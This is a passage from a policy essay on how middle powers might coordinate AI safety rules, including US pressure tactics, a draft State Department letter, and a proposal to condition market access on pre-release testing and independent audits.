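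Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists ways the United States could put pressure on even a modest technology partnership. The United States could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, threaten tariffs on semiconductors or use its security relationships to discourage participation. Japan's Noetra project, for example, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips to develop models for robots, which would expose it to American jurisdiction. The United States also keeps tens of thousands of troops in Japan and South Korea. A compensation fund could make up for lost export income, but neither India nor the European Union could easily replace an American promise to defend South Korea.

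The United States may already be asking countries to choose between its AI initiatives and others. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft said that countries could not combine membership in Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Its immediate target seems to have been the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both groups. But as Brookings observes, the draft never mentions China, and its wording could also cover a middle-power coalition.

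Middle powers have some leverage, since American chipmakers depend on European and Japanese equipment and on Korean memory. Brookings advises them not to use it as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It recommends that they stockpile chips, buy from several suppliers and use software that can move between clouds. The proposal to deter superintelligence relies on the threat, because it would stop a superpower's projects by cutting off what they depend on. Whether making the threat is reckless depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is without it.

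Advice from Forethought, a research organisation, leans towards bargaining with the United States. It suggests that middle powers secure access to frontier AI, build up factories, robots and energy supplies, and seek an arrangement under which an American superintelligence would refuse to crush them. This would spare them an economic war with the country that protects many of them, but it would leave the decision to build superintelligence to the United States, which is the risk the coalition's designers want to avoid.

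### Market access with conditions

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed a milder plan in an October 2026 Project Syndicate commentary, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. Under their plan, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and members of the European Union would admit AI models to their combined market only if the developers met agreed safety requirements, including testing before release and independent audits. These countries would also share test facilities and an incident-reporting system.

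A coalition of middle powers would extend the European Union's approach to more countries. In the earlier example, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion made a fifth of its sales in the Union, and exclusion cost it €1 billion a year at a profit margin of 25%. If the coalition's combined market accounted for half the developer's sales, exclusion would cost it €2.5 billion a year.

The burden would also be easier to share. A member would lose access only to models whose developers refused the tests, and most developers would probably comply, since they would need only one audit if every member accepted it. The auditors would need some supervision, however, or developers would choose the least demanding one. A member could also exempt a popular model to attract investment while the others kept it out. The agreement would need a rule for this, such as letting the other members stop recognising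 that country's approvals.

The United States is less likely to retaliate against a common testing rule than against an embargo, but it still could. It has threatened Europe over digital fines and content rules that applied only there, and the June order to Anthropic showed that it can cut foreigners off from a model within hours. If it did so to punish a common testing rule, countries with no strong developer of their own would suffer most. Shared facilities that could run models with public weights would reduce the harm.

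The plan has the same gap as the narrow reading of the AI Act, because a company that used a dangerous model only for its own research would have nothing to submit for testing. Members could also require audits of a company's internal models before giving any of its products market access, and a company with large sales abroad might accept. But a government that wanted superintelligence for military reasons could compensate the company for the lost customers.

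More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency, but their endorsement doesn't commit anyone to fund the agency or obey it. An agency that set common tests and collected incident reports would need little more than a budget on the scale of the IAEA's. One that could order an embargo would also need rules for compensating members hit by retaliation. The European Union could not agree on such rules for Belgium. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to bring a common safety agenda, including clear red lines for frontier AI, to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.
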